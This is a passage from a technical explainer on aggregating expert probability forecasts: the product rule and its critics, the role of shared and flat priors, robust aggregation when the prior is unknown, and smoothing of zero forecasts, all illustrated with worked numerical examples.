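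In *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution*, Lindley called one axiom unsatisfactory because it makes results for discrete outcomes conflict with those for continuous quantities. Multiplication can easily produce similar inconsistencies. In the earlier example with three outcomes, the product rule gave outcome A 57%. Merging B and C into one outcome before multiplying gives A 60%, although the sources' opinions are the same. Lindley argued that the conflict disappears in a coherent approach, where every probability comes from a single consistent distribution.

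Clemen's *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* raises the objection that matters most for the product rule, which is that Morris's multiplicative rule doesn't let the decision maker express a belief that their own forecast and the expert's depend on each other. Clemen traced the problem to calibration. The decision maker has to calibrate the expert's information, and doing this properly requires the complicated likelihood that Morris's axioms were meant to avoid.

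For example, suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and the decision maker has read a news story that points the right way 80% of the time. Half the time the expert has read the same story, and the other half the expert has a separate hint that is just as reliable. Either way, the expert reports 80% or 20%, and 80% of the events that get an 80% forecast happen. The expert is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, so the rule counts a report of 80% as 4-to-1 evidence.

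For this decision maker, however, the same report can have two different strengths:

| The decision maker's story | Expert says 80% if the event happens | Expert says 80% if it does not | Strength of the report | Correct forecast | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to yes | 90% | 60% | 3 to 2 | 86% | 94% |
| Points to no | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 | 50% | 50% |

When the expert agrees with the story, the decision maker can't tell whether the expert has new evidence or has read the same thing. Disagreement must come from separate evidence, which deserves its full weight. No single calibration curve for the expert can handle both cases. The decision maker needs to know how likely each report is given both the outcome and what they already know, which again requires the joint likelihood.

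French wrote the other paper. Dawid and colleagues cite it, along with papers by Winkler, Lindley, Schervish and Clemen, as criticism of the axiomatic approach. Morris replied in *Observations on Expert Aggregation*.

Winkler's introduction, *Expert Resolution*, contrasted the axiomatic approach with a modelling approach. An axiom restricts the formula, whereas a model describes how the experts' reports arise, and the formula then follows from Bayes' rule. Modelling makes the assumptions visible, and someone who dislikes one can change it. Winkler had already built such a model in 1981, and French and Lindley did so in 1985.

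Genest and Zidek surveyed the whole field in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). They criticized expert weights for discriminating between experts only in "vague, somewhat ill defined ways", and favoured Bayesian updating when one decision maker consults a panel of experts. Clemen and Winkler agreed in a 1999 review, but warned that Bayesian updating is very hard to apply because the decision maker has to specify a joint likelihood that captures how precise and how biased each expert is and how the experts depend on one another. The product rule results when this likelihood takes its simplest form, so the case for using the rule in practice depends largely on how much the simplification harms the combined forecast.

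### The same formula elsewhere

Researchers in other fields arrived at the same multiplication. In machine learning, the best-known version is the naive Bayes classifier, a simple method for sorting items into categories. To decide whether an email is spam, it starts with the overall odds of spam and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each word. Suppose that 40% of emails are spam, that "prize" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of other mail, and that "meeting" appears in 2% of spam and 10% of other mail. The odds that an email containing both words is spam are 2/3 × 20 × 1/5, or 8 to 3, which is a 73% chance.

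Here the words take the place of the experts. Each word contributes a likelihood rather than a posterior, so there is no repeated prior to divide out. Anyone with a collection of sorted emails can estimate the likelihoods by counting. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent given the category. If "prize" and "claim" always appear together, it multiplies by 20 twice for one piece of evidence, which is the same problem as in the news-story example.

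Geoffrey Hinton's product of experts, from around 2000, multiplies the distributions of several models and rescales the result. Unlike the experts in Morris's setting, the models are trained together so that their product fits the data. They don't need to be conditionally independent or individually calibrated, because training can adjust each model to what the others contribute. A decision maker who consults human experts usually can't retrain them this way.

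A few years earlier, Jacobs (1995) had brought the older literature on expert opinion to a neural-network journal in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*. Jacobs names the high correlation that typically occurs among experts as the main obstacle to combining them, and calls for either training procedures that make the experts relatively independent or combination methods that model the dependence.

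Dietrich's 2010 derivation, which the previous section followed, belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups reach collective decisions. Morris's theory requires a decision maker with opinions about the experts. Dietrich does without this person and treats the group as an imaginary agent with its own beliefs, subject to three axioms. The first is that each member updates on their own evidence by Bayes' rule. The second is that the group's belief comes from applying Bayes' rule to everyone's evidence together. The third is that, for each piece of evidence, the group adopts the likelihoods of the member who observed it.

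The last axiom replaces the calibration step that caused Morris so much trouble. Dietrich defends it by arguing that other members may have no opinion about how likely the evidence was, and may even lack the concepts to describe it. A juror who doesn't know what a suspicious smile looks like can't say how often guilty people have one. But the axiom requires the group to trust each member's interpretation of what they saw, so it doesn't protect against a member who habitually overrates their own evidence. Dietrich's formula also accounts for the members' shared prior, which Morris's plain product does not. Marcus Pivato independently obtained related results in a 2008 working paper.

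Philosophers asked how a person should respond to learning what someone else believes. Easwaran and colleagues wanted a shortcut for cases where full Bayesian updating is too demanding. Their best-known rule, Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", multiplies one's own odds by the other person's. They show that this gives the same result as updating on the other person's report by Bayes' rule if the likelihood of the report has a certain simple form. For a yes/no question, the results match if the reported odds equal the report's strength as evidence, as they did for the calibrated sources with separate hints.

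They also showed that the rule gives the same result in any order, as the product rule does, and that it matches results about majority voting that go back to Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose that ten peers each report 80% or 20%, and someone who starts at 50% multiplies their odds. Opposing reports cancel, so the result depends only on the margin, not on the number of peers. Six reports of 80% and four of 20% give 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, the same as two reports of 80% alone.

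Easwaran and colleagues add that, in a wide range of cases, the rule preserves agreement about which things are independent. Suppose that two people both think events A and B are independent. One gives each event 20%, and the other gives each 80%. Averaging their probabilities for the four possible combinations gives a 34% chance that both events happen, although each event has a 50% chance, so A and B now look related. Multiplying and rescaling gives 25%, so they remain independent. According to Seaver, Dalkey showed in 1972 that combining by addition generally destroys the multiplicative properties of probabilities, and that combining by multiplication destroys the additive ones. The 57% and 60% for outcome A are an example of the second problem.

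Clemen's objection to Morris also applies to Upco. Upco counts a peer's 80% as 4-to-1 evidence whatever the listener already knows, which overcounts the evidence when the two have read the same things. Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco as a rule for people who can't do the full calculation, so the objection limits when to use the rule but doesn't refute it.

In *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Pettigrew and Weisberg bring the two philosophical routes to Upco, Dietrich's and that of Easwaran and colleagues, under a single account. Dietrich's argument concerns opinions about objective chances, such as a coin's bias. Pettigrew and Weisberg also show that laypeople can sometimes use Upco to resolve a disagreement between experts. For example, a layperson with a flat opinion about a coin's bias can multiply two experts' opinions and adopt the result. Winkler had pooled opinions about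 the same kind of quantity in 1968, with the experts' curves representing the flips they had watched.

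## What do an uninformative prior and the choice of outcomes do to the result?

Upco, the philosophers' rule from the previous section, multiplies the forecasts without dividing out their shared prior. This is correct if that prior is flat, meaning that it gives each of the K possible outcomes a probability of 1/K. The product rule then divides every outcome's product by the same number, (1/K)^(n−1) for n forecasts, and rescaling cancels it. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) state in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that multiplying odds matches their own method of pooling evidence if the signals are independent and the prior is flat.

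An uninformative prior is meant to favor no outcome, and the usual choice is a flat one. The prior to divide out is the one the sources started from, which a decision maker cannot infer from their own ignorance. A decision maker who picks a flat prior because they know nothing about the question therefore cannot conclude that there is nothing to divide out.

Suppose an event happens in 10% of cases, and three sources have only this information. Each reports 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds gives 1 to 729, a probability of about 0.14%. The right answer is 10%, because none of the sources has any evidence beyond the base rate.

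The decision maker can also err in the other direction, by dividing each report by the 10% base rate but then starting from a flat prior. The result is 50%, because each report equals the base rate, and the calculation has discarded the base rate that all three sources knew.

As with Dietrich's two reports of 75%, the correct combined forecast depends on the sources' priors. Mennen's online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts with independent evidence who each report 25%. The combined forecast should be 10% if both started from a prior of 50%, and 50% if both started from a prior of 10%, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both cases.

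The rarer the event, the more the prior matters. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2026) describes a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have and two conditionally independent tests for it. Of the newborns who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, compared with 20% for test B. A newborn who tests positive on both has a 98.3% probability of having the trait. A positive result on test A multiplies the odds by 231, and one on test B multiplies them by about 25, so together they raise the odds from 1:99 to about 58:1. Multiplying the 70% and 20% forecasts and normalizing, without correcting for the 1% prior, gives 37%.

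Piccione and Rubinstein asked students in New York and at the University of East Anglia versions of this question, and only a small minority answered correctly. The common answers to the original question were 14% (the two figures multiplied), 20% (the smaller), 45% (the average), 70% (the larger) and 76% (the chance that at least one of two independent events with these probabilities happens). None of these formulas uses the base rate. The students had no money at stake, and Piccione and Rubinstein do not claim that the mix of answers is typical of any wider population.

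### Flat over which outcomes?

A flat prior over "rain" and "no rain" gives rain a 50% chance, but one over "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain" gives it 67%. A flat prior therefore depends on how the outcomes are listed, and multiplying forecasts without correcting for the prior implicitly assumes the flat prior for whichever list is used.

Suppose three sources have no evidence about X and each reports 50%. Multiplying the reports gives 50%. Now the question writer splits "not X" into three equally likely bins. Each source still gives X 50%, and gives each bin one-sixth. The product for X is 1/8, and the product for each bin is 1/216, for a total of 1/72 across the three bins. After rescaling, X has a probability of 90%.

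Splitting "not X" into three equal bins changes the uncorrected product even if every source still reports 50% for X. A flat prior over the four outcomes gives X only 25%, so each 50% report counts as 3-to-1 evidence for X. Three such reports turn prior odds of 1 to 3 into 9 to 1. If n sources report 50% for X and "not X" has m equal bins, the uncorrected product gives X odds of m^(n−1) to 1. With ten sources and three bins, that is 19,683 to 1. Splitting X instead would produce equally extreme odds against X. Dividing out the sources' actual prior, one-half for X and one-sixth for each bin, gives 50% however the outcomes are split.

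Continuous quantities have the same problem, because a curve that is flat on one scale may not be flat on another. Suppose two sources know only that a square tile has sides between 1 and 3 meters, and consider every length in that range equally likely. Both give a 50% chance that the side is under 2 meters. Multiplying their flat curves over length gives another flat curve, so the combined forecast is still 50%. If the sources express the same opinions as curves over the tile's area, from 1 to 9 square meters, the curves are higher for small areas. Multiplying these curves gives a 63% chance that the area is under 4 square meters, which is the same event as a side under 2 meters. With ten such sources, the combined forecast would be 99.6%.

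The geometric pool does not have this problem. Mennen points out that converting a curve to another scale multiplies it by a conversion factor at each point, and that the geometric average of several converted curves contains this factor once. The product of n converted curves contains it n times. Dividing the product by the shared prior n−1 times, with the prior converted to the same scale, removes the extra n−1 factors.

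### Merging outcomes before combining

Even a decision maker who knows the right prior has to choose an outcome set on which the sources are conditionally independent. Suppose that A, B and C are equally likely beforehand, and that each of two sources has evidence with likelihoods of 1, 2 and 0.5:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Source 1's likelihoods | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
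| Source 2's likelihoods | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Product | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Combined forecast | 19% | 76% | 5% |

If the sources are independent given each of the three outcomes, 19% is the right probability for A. A decision maker who only cares about A might first merge B and C into "not A". Each source's likelihood for "not A" is then the average of 2 and 0.5, which is 1.25. Multiplying a prior of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for "not A" by both sources' likelihoods gives A a probability of 24%. If the decision maker also wrongly assumes a flat prior over A and "not A", and so multiplies the reported odds without correction, the probability of A is 14%.

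The 24% is too high because the merged calculation keeps treating B and C as equally likely, although source 1's evidence makes B four times as likely as C. If A is false, B now has a probability of 80%, so the likelihood of source 2's evidence is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7, but the merged calculation uses 1.25 again. The sources are independent given A, B or C, but not given "not A", because both sources' evidence helps to tell B from C.

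Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who studies forecasting, describes the underlying problem in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*. The likelihood of the evidence E under the merged outcome is a weighted average:

P(E | B or C) = [π(B) × P(E | B) + π(C) × P(E | C)] / [π(B) + π(C)]

The weights are prior probabilities, so the strength of the evidence for or against A depends on how likely B is relative to C. Sevilla found this surprising because people often treat the prior as the subjective part of Bayes' rule and the likelihood as the objective part, so that researchers can publish likelihoods and let readers supply their own priors. In Sevilla's example, a researcher has evidence about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident, natural spread from animals or a designed bioweapon. The researcher cannot summarize that evidence in one number for readers who only want to know whether the virus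 came from a laboratory accident.

One reader's comment under the essay illustrates this with a coin that is fair, two-headed or two-tailed. Two people could both give "fair" a 50% chance, but one has ruled out two tails and the other has ruled out two heads. If the coin lands heads, the first person should count that as evidence against a fair coin, and the second should count it as proof that the coin is fair.

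Another commenter objected that this is a common mistake and not a paradox, since the likelihood of "B or C" has no definite value until someone specifies how likely B and C are. That seems right, but the mistake is easy to make. Sevilla made a version of it in software for explaining Bayesian networks, which are models of how uncertain variables depend on one another. The software reduced each piece of evidence to a likelihood for "A" and one for "not A" before multiplying, and its results were far from correct. They improved when Sevilla multiplied the likelihoods for each outcome separately and merged the outcomes only at the end.

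The error is worst when different sources rule out different alternatives. Suppose A, B and C start out equally likely, one source has 100-to-1 evidence against B, and another has 100-to-1 evidence against C. Multiplying the likelihoods for all three outcomes gives A a probability of 98%. If each source's likelihoods for B and C are averaged first, each source provides about 2-to-1 evidence against "not A", and A gets only 66%.

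Sevilla suggests averaging the likelihoods equally as a fallback when nobody knows the prior, but equal weights are right only for the first update. Evidence that distinguishes B from C makes their probabilities unequal, so the next source needs different weights. Merging B and C is harmless if at most one source has evidence that distinguishes between them.

#### Independence on every yes/no question

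With three or more outcomes, sources can almost never be independent both on the full list and on each yes/no version of the question. The issue arose with PROSPECTOR, a computer program for mineral exploration, which assumed that pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and also given that the hypothesis is false. In 1981, Pednault, Zucker and Muresan claimed that under these assumptions no evidence could change a probability when there are more than two hypotheses. Glymour's *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating* (1985) gives a counterexample in which one piece of evidence proves one hypothesis and eliminates the other two.

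Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, proved what is left of the claim: at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given outcome. The proof writes out the independence conditions for two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, and adds them up over all K outcomes. This gives

(K−2) × P(E₁) × P(E₂) = (K−2) × P(E₁ and E₂)

With two outcomes, both sides are zero and the equation imposes nothing. With three or more, E₁ and E₂ must be independent even before anyone knows the outcome. But two pieces of evidence that both bear on the same outcome tend to appear together, as the two sources' hints did in the example of 1,000 events. Combining the two requirements gives

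[P(E₁) − P(E₁ | k)] × [P(E₂) − P(E₂ | k)] = 0

for every outcome k, so at least one of the two pieces of evidence has no bearing on k.

Johnson uses measurement to show that independence given each outcome is often a reasonable assumption, but independence given an outcome's negation usually isn't and should be dropped. Suppose two instruments with separate errors measure the same quantity. Given that the true value is 20, their readings are independent. Given only that the value is not 20, they are dependent, because a reading of 25 on one makes a reading near 25 on the other much more likely. So if a panel answers "A or not A?", "B or not B?" and "C or not C?" as separate questions, its answers should not be multiplied question by question.

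Averaging log odds is also sensitive to the outcome set. In Mennen's example, three experts forecast outcomes A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

By symmetry, each outcome should get one-third. The geometric pool gives one-third when it combines forecasts for all three outcomes together, but 32.5% when each outcome is a separate yes/no question, so the three add up to only 97%. The product rule with a flat prior over the three outcomes also gives one-third for all three together, but if the decision maker merges two outcomes first, it gives the remaining one 30.8%. The linear pool gives one-third either way, which is one of Mennen's main arguments for it. Rescaling the three yes/no forecasts would make them add up to one, but Mennen objects that the forecast for A would then depend on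 whether anyone had also asked about B and C.

### The prior on an unknown rate

A prior is easiest to express as a number of observations when the unknown is a rate, such as the share of a new rocket's launches that will succeed. The Beta distributions, which Winkler's coin experts used, have two parameters, a and b. The curve's height at a rate r is proportional to r^(a−1) × (1−r)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. Babic and colleagues call the parameters pseudo-counts, meaning that a prior behaves like observations made before the real ones. In these terms, the flat prior, Beta(1,1), amounts to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

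Suppose five experts start from the flat prior, and each sees one launch that nobody else saw, and all five launches fail. Each expert's opinion is then Beta(1,2), with a mean of 1/3. Someone who had seen all five failures would have Beta(1,6), with a mean of 1/7, or about 14%.

Adding up the experts' parameters, which looks like pooling their observations, gives Beta(5,10). Its mean is 1/3, the same as each expert's. The sum contains the five real failures, but it also contains the imaginary success and the imaginary failure five times each. With 100 experts and 100 failures, the mean would still be 1/3, when it should be 1/102. The correct formula subtracts the repeated prior:

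a = a₁ + … + aₙ − (n−1)a₀

where a₀ is the prior's parameter, and likewise for b.

Multiplying the five curves over the rate, by contrast, gives the right answer without any correction, because the flat prior is constant on that scale. Adding parameters also multiplies the experts' curves, but over the log odds of success. The prior that was flat over the rate has a hump in the middle over log odds, and the product includes that hump five times.

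Jeffreys's prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, comes from a rule that gives equivalent priors on every scale. For a rate, it is Beta(½,½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the flat prior does. It still has to be divided out:

| | Flat prior, Beta(1,1) | Jeffreys prior, Beta(½,½) |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert after one failure | Beta(1,2), mean 33% | Beta(½,1½), mean 25% |
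| Correct combination | Beta(1,6), mean 14% | Beta(½,5½), mean 8% |
| Parameters added | Beta(5,10), mean 33% | Beta(2½,7½), mean 25% |
| Curves over the rate multiplied without correction | Beta(1,6), mean 14% | No valid distribution |

The last entry fails because each expert's curve rises without limit as the rate approaches zero. The area under one such curve is finite, but the area under the product of five is infinite, so the product cannot be rescaled to have an area of one. The correct answers also differ between the two columns because, with only five launches, the estimated rate still depends on which uninformative prior the experts used.

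A decision maker who assumes that the experts shared a prior they never had will also misjudge their evidence. In an example from Babic and colleagues, two people draw from an urn of white and blue balls, one starting from a Beta(1,1) prior and the other from Beta(10,10). Each draws ten different balls, six of them white. The first person now gives the next ball a 58% chance of being white, and the second gives it 53%. If the decision maker assumes that both started from the flat prior, the second person's Beta(16,14) looks like the result of drawing 15 white balls and 13 blue ones, although that person drew only ten. Pooling on that assumption gives 55%, while updating one flat prior on all 20 balls gives 59%.

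Single-number forecasts contain even less of this information. Babic and colleagues also describe Ahmed, who saw 30 heads in 100 coin tosses, and Beatrice, who saw 3 in 10, so both forecast 30%. If they saw different tosses, together they have 33 heads in 110, but someone given only the two forecasts can't tell whether to base the pooled opinion on 10, 100 or 110 tosses.

### When nobody knows the prior

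All these corrections require knowing the prior the sources started from. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) studies how well a decision maker can combine forecasts without knowing that prior or having a track record to learn it from.

They compare any rule with an imaginary expert who knows the prior and sees all the evidence. A rule's loss is how much worse its expected Brier score is than the expert's. This equals the average squared gap between their forecasts, so a rule that is always 15 percentage points away from the expert has a loss of 0.0225. A rule's worst-case loss is its loss in the situation where that loss is largest. The calculations assume a yes/no question and calibrated sources that share a prior.

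For two sources, the linear pool's worst-case loss is 0.0625. This happens when the prior is 50%, one source learns nothing and the other learns the truth. The average is then 25% or 75%, which is 25 points from the right answer.

Arieli and colleagues propose applying the product rule with the average of the two reports as a guess at the prior. Reports of 40% and 80% give a guessed prior of 60% and a combined forecast of 64%, and two reports of 80% give 80%. The rule's worst-case loss is 0.0260. This occurs when the true prior is 12%, one source has no evidence and reports 12%, and the other reports either 0% or 74.6%. When the second source reports 74.6%, that is the correct forecast, but the rule guesses a prior of 43% and forecasts 34%, because it counts the first source's 12% as evidence against the event when it is only the base rate. Shifting the guessed prior slightly toward 0% when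 the reports average at most 50%, and toward 100% otherwise, lowers the worst-case loss to 0.0250.

No rule can get below 0.0225. Arieli and colleagues prove this with two situations. In the first, the prior is about 19% and each source reports either 0% or 50%. In the second, the prior is about 81% and each source reports either 50% or 100%. If both sources report 50%, the correct forecast is 81% in the first situation, because both found evidence for the event, and 19% in the second, because both found evidence against it. The decision maker cannot tell which situation this is and can do no better than 50%, which is 31 points off in either case. Both sources report 50% about 24% of the time, and 0.24 times 0.31 squared is about 0.0225.

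Adding sources makes the worst case worse. Suppose that 75 of 100 conditionally independent experts report 75% and the other 25 report 25%. If the prior is 50%, this is roughly the split to expect when the event is true, and the product rule gives odds of more than 10²³ to 1 in favor. If the prior is 70%, it is roughly the split to expect when the event is false, and the odds are more than a trillion to one against. Arieli and colleagues extend this example by adding more priors, each confusable with the next, and prove that as the number of experts grows, the best worst-case loss approaches 0.25, the same loss as ignoring the experts and always forecasting 50%. Their lower bound on the loss is weak for small panels. With n experts, it is 1/4 − 3√(log n / n), which is about zero for 1,000 experts and 0.16 for 10,000.

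Later work nearly closed the gap for two sources. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) computes a near-optimal rule numerically, with a worst-case loss of 0.0226. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) matches that loss with a simple formula that adds the two sources' log odds and multiplies the sum by 0.517. A factor of 0.5 would give the geometric pool, and a factor of 1 the uncorrected product. So if the prior could be anything, the safest rule of this kind is almost a plain average of log odds. For example, the formula combines two reports of 80% into a forecast of just under 81%.

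Chen and colleagues also consider sources whose evidence concerns a hidden situation that only makes the event more or less likely. For example, the chance of rain may be either 1/6 or 1, depending on atmospheric conditions. Two weather services with separate instruments are independent given the conditions, but not given whether it rains, like the people who watched different flips of the same coin. The decision maker knows neither the prior nor the chance of rain in each condition.

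Suppose that one source reports 1/6 and the other 5/6. If the possible chances are 0 and 5/6, a report of 5/6 can only occur in the rainier condition, so the correct forecast is 5/6. If they are 1/6 and 1, a report of 1/6 can only occur in the drier one, and the correct forecast is 1/6. From this pair of cases, Chen and colleagues prove that no rule can have a worst-case loss below 0.0234. Their formula reaches 0.0255 with a factor of 0.585, and older rules do worse:

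| Rule for two sources | Worst-case loss, independent given the outcome | Worst-case loss, independent given a hidden situation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Average of the reports as the prior | 0.0260 | 0.0311 |
| Same, with the guess shifted | 0.0250 | 0.0303 |
| Same as the second row, dividing out only part of the guessed prior | 0.0260 | 0.0298 |
| Chen and colleagues' formula | 0.0226 | 0.0255 |
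| Lower limit for any rule | 0.0225 | 0.0234 |

The rule that divides out only part of the prior comes from Kong and colleagues' work on base rate neglect. In the first column, its best setting divides out the whole prior, so it matches the rule in the second row.

These figures rank rules by their worst case, which may be rare. The 0.517 formula does worst when the prior is 81%, one source repeats it, and the other source has nearly decisive evidence in most cases but sometimes reports 20%. When that source reports 20%, the formula gives 51%.

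A decision maker who can watch the sources over many comparable questions can infer the prior, because a calibrated source's forecasts must average out to it. So a source whose rain forecasts average 30% started from a prior of 30%. Chen and colleagues note that if the sources are independent given the outcome, knowing how often each source makes each forecast therefore removes the loss entirely. If the sources are independent only given a hidden situation, the worst-case loss is at least 0.0225 even with this knowledge, because different hidden situations can produce the same mix of forecasts. A version of Chen and colleagues' formula that uses the inferred prior has a worst-case loss of 0.0228.

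## Why smooth the forecasts before multiplying them, and what does it cost?

Dietrich's derivation of the product rule assumed that no source reports a probability of exactly zero, but real sources often do. Someone who answers in whole percentages writes 0% for anything below half a percent, and a statistical model may give zero to outcomes that never occurred in its data. Smoothing mixes each forecast with a small share of a flat or prior distribution, so that every outcome has some probability.

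### Vetoes and deadlocks

Multiplying forecasts lets a single source rule out an outcome by giving it 0%, whatever the other sources report. Suppose the prior is 50%, nine sources give an event 99%, and a tenth gives it 0%. The first nine reports multiply to odds of about 9 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favor of the event, but the combined forecast is still 0%. The linear pool gives 89%.

The geometric pool has the same problem as the product, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and treats the linear pool's lack of it as a disadvantage. That paper considers groups whose members may want to block outcomes they detest, but in forecasting a zero may be a mistake. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* avoids the issue by defining the geometric pool only for forecasts without zeros.

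Vetoes can be useful when the zeros are trustworthy. *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012) points out that vetoes help geologists reproduce the order in which sediments were deposited. If one data source shows that a type of rock cannot occur at some spot, the combined forecast should give it zero probability there, whatever the other sources indicate.

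Multiplying unsmoothed forecasts fails when the sources together rule out every outcome. If one source gives an event 0% and another gives it 100%, the product is zero for both outcomes, and rescaling means dividing zero by zero. With more than two outcomes, this can happen even if no source is certain what will happen, as when three sources each rule out a different one of three outcomes.

Tammet and colleagues note that software that returns 50% in such a case follows a convention, not the product rule. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a fuller convention in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, a test of combined forecasts from language models. They return 0% if any report is 0% and none is 100%, 100% if any is 100% and none is 0%, and 50% if both occur. They say they apply this to every rule they test, so even under the plain average, reports of 0% and 60% would combine to 0% instead of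 30%.

The statistician Dennis Lindley, one of the critics of Morris's axioms, used the name "Cromwell's rule" for the principle that nobody should give a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone does not settle. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page by a University of Cambridge programme on risk, traces the name to a letter of 1650 in which Oliver Cromwell asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. Giving this even one chance in a million lets someone change their mind if astronauts bring back cheese, which a probability of zero would never allow.

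Lindley's "Cromwell's rule" is to avoid giving a prior probability of zero to anything that could happen. A zero in a product of forecasts has the same effect as a zero in a prior, because no later source can raise it. Smoothing applies the rule to a source's forecast by replacing its zeros with small positive probabilities. Impossible outcomes, such as victory for a candidate who was never on the ballot, should be removed before smoothing, which would otherwise give them some probability.

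### How much to smooth

The simplest method mixes each forecast with a flat one. With K outcomes and a smoothing share e, the smoothed forecast is

q'(k) = (1−e) × q(k) + e/K

This limits how much evidence one source can supply. The most extreme report gives one outcome 100% and another 0%. After smoothing, the ratio between them is

(1 − e + e/K) / (e/K) = 1 + K(1−e)/e

With four outcomes and e = 5%, a probability of 100% becomes 96.25% and one of 0% becomes 1.25%, so the ratio between two outcomes in a single smoothed forecast can't exceed 77 to 1. With e = 1% the limit is 397 to 1, and with e = 10% it is 37 to 1.

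The choice of e can decide the result. Suppose that four outcomes are equally likely beforehand. Two sources report (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and a third reports (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The table smooths all three reports by the same share and then multiplies them. The last two columns give the log score, on which lower is better:

| Smoothing share e | First outcome | Second outcome | Log score if the first happens | Log score if the second happens |
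|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40% | Infinite | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 40% | 4.42 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 11% | 36% | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 33% | 26% | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| 10% | 45% | 22% | 0.79 | 1.53 |

When e passes about 4%, the first outcome replaces the second as the most likely. Nothing in the reports shows which row is right. Choosing e means judging how far to trust the third source's zero, and a decision maker who accepts a software default has not made that judgment themselves.

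The last two columns show the drawback of smoothing. If the third source was right to exclude the first outcome, smoothing takes probability away from the outcomes that could still happen. Moving from e = 0.1% to e = 5% worsens the log score by about 0.4 if the first outcome doesn't happen and improves it by about 3.3 if it does. The larger value is therefore better only if the first outcome's real chance, given all three reports, is above roughly 11%.

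The third source may also have rounded a small probability down to zero. If it rounded 0.4%, the unsmoothed product gives the first outcome 16%. If it rounded 0.001%, the product gives 0.05%. If possible, asking the source for another digit or two would be better than smoothing.

### Smoothing as a chance that the source failed

The formula looks like a patch, but a version of it follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that a source has failed with probability e, in the sense that its report carries no information about the outcome. It may have misread the question, or its software may have crashed and returned a default. If the source has not failed, the right forecast after hearing its report is q(k). If it has failed, the right forecast is still the prior, π(k). The decision maker doesn't know which is the case, so the two forecasts have to be averaged by their probabilities:

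q'(k) = (1−e) × q(k) + e × π(k)

This is exactly a mixture with the prior. The weight e is the probability that the source failed given its report, which can be very different from its overall failure rate. Suppose a program fails on 1% of questions and always returns 0% when it fails, but also returns 0% on 4% of the questions where it works. When it returns 0%, e is about 20%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the same reasoning for scientific estimates of very small risks. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. Writing A for "the argument is sound" and X for the catastrophe, they use

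P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. Then P(X) is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Even if the report's figure were zero, only the first term would be zero, and P(X) would still be one in a million.

Ord and colleagues point out that when a risk is estimated at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so a flaw in the estimate would probably mean that the risk is higher than reported. For middling estimates, a flaw might just as well mean that the risk is lower. They add that correcting for possible flaws matters little for ordinary probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

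Published error rates give some idea of what e might be. One statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that 1% to 2% of doses are wrong, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. In the example with four outcomes, setting e to 0.1% gives the first outcome a probability of 1%, and setting it to 11% gives 47%. But these rates don't measure e itself. Most of the flaws in the journal sample were rounding and transcription errors, which need not make a result worthless, and some seriously flawed papers never get retracted.

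The failure interpretation also explains how smoothing lets the other sources overrule a zero. With e = 5%, the decision maker in the example starts with a 5% probability that the third source has failed. The other two reports strongly favor the outcome the third source excluded, so taking them into account raises the probability of failure to 36%.

#### Flat or prior

Smoothing toward a flat forecast adds false evidence unless the prior is also flat. Suppose an event has a prior of 1%, and five sources with no further evidence each report 1%. Moving each report 5% of the way toward 50% turns it into 3.45%. Dividing out the prior then makes each report look like 3.5-to-1 evidence for the event, and multiplying the five together raises its probability to 85%. Smoothing toward the prior instead leaves each report, and the combined forecast, at 1%.

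Flat smoothing also gives different results when someone splits an outcome into more bins, for the reasons in the previous section. Smoothing toward the prior does not, as long as the prior for each bin is right. Dividing the smoothed forecast by the prior shows why it adds nothing of its own:

q'(k)/π(k) = (1−e) × q(k)/π(k) + e

A source that repeats the prior has a ratio of 1 for every outcome, both before and after smoothing. A source that gives an outcome zero probability has a ratio of e for that outcome after smoothing, so with e = 5% a single source can divide an outcome's prior by at most 20 before rescaling.

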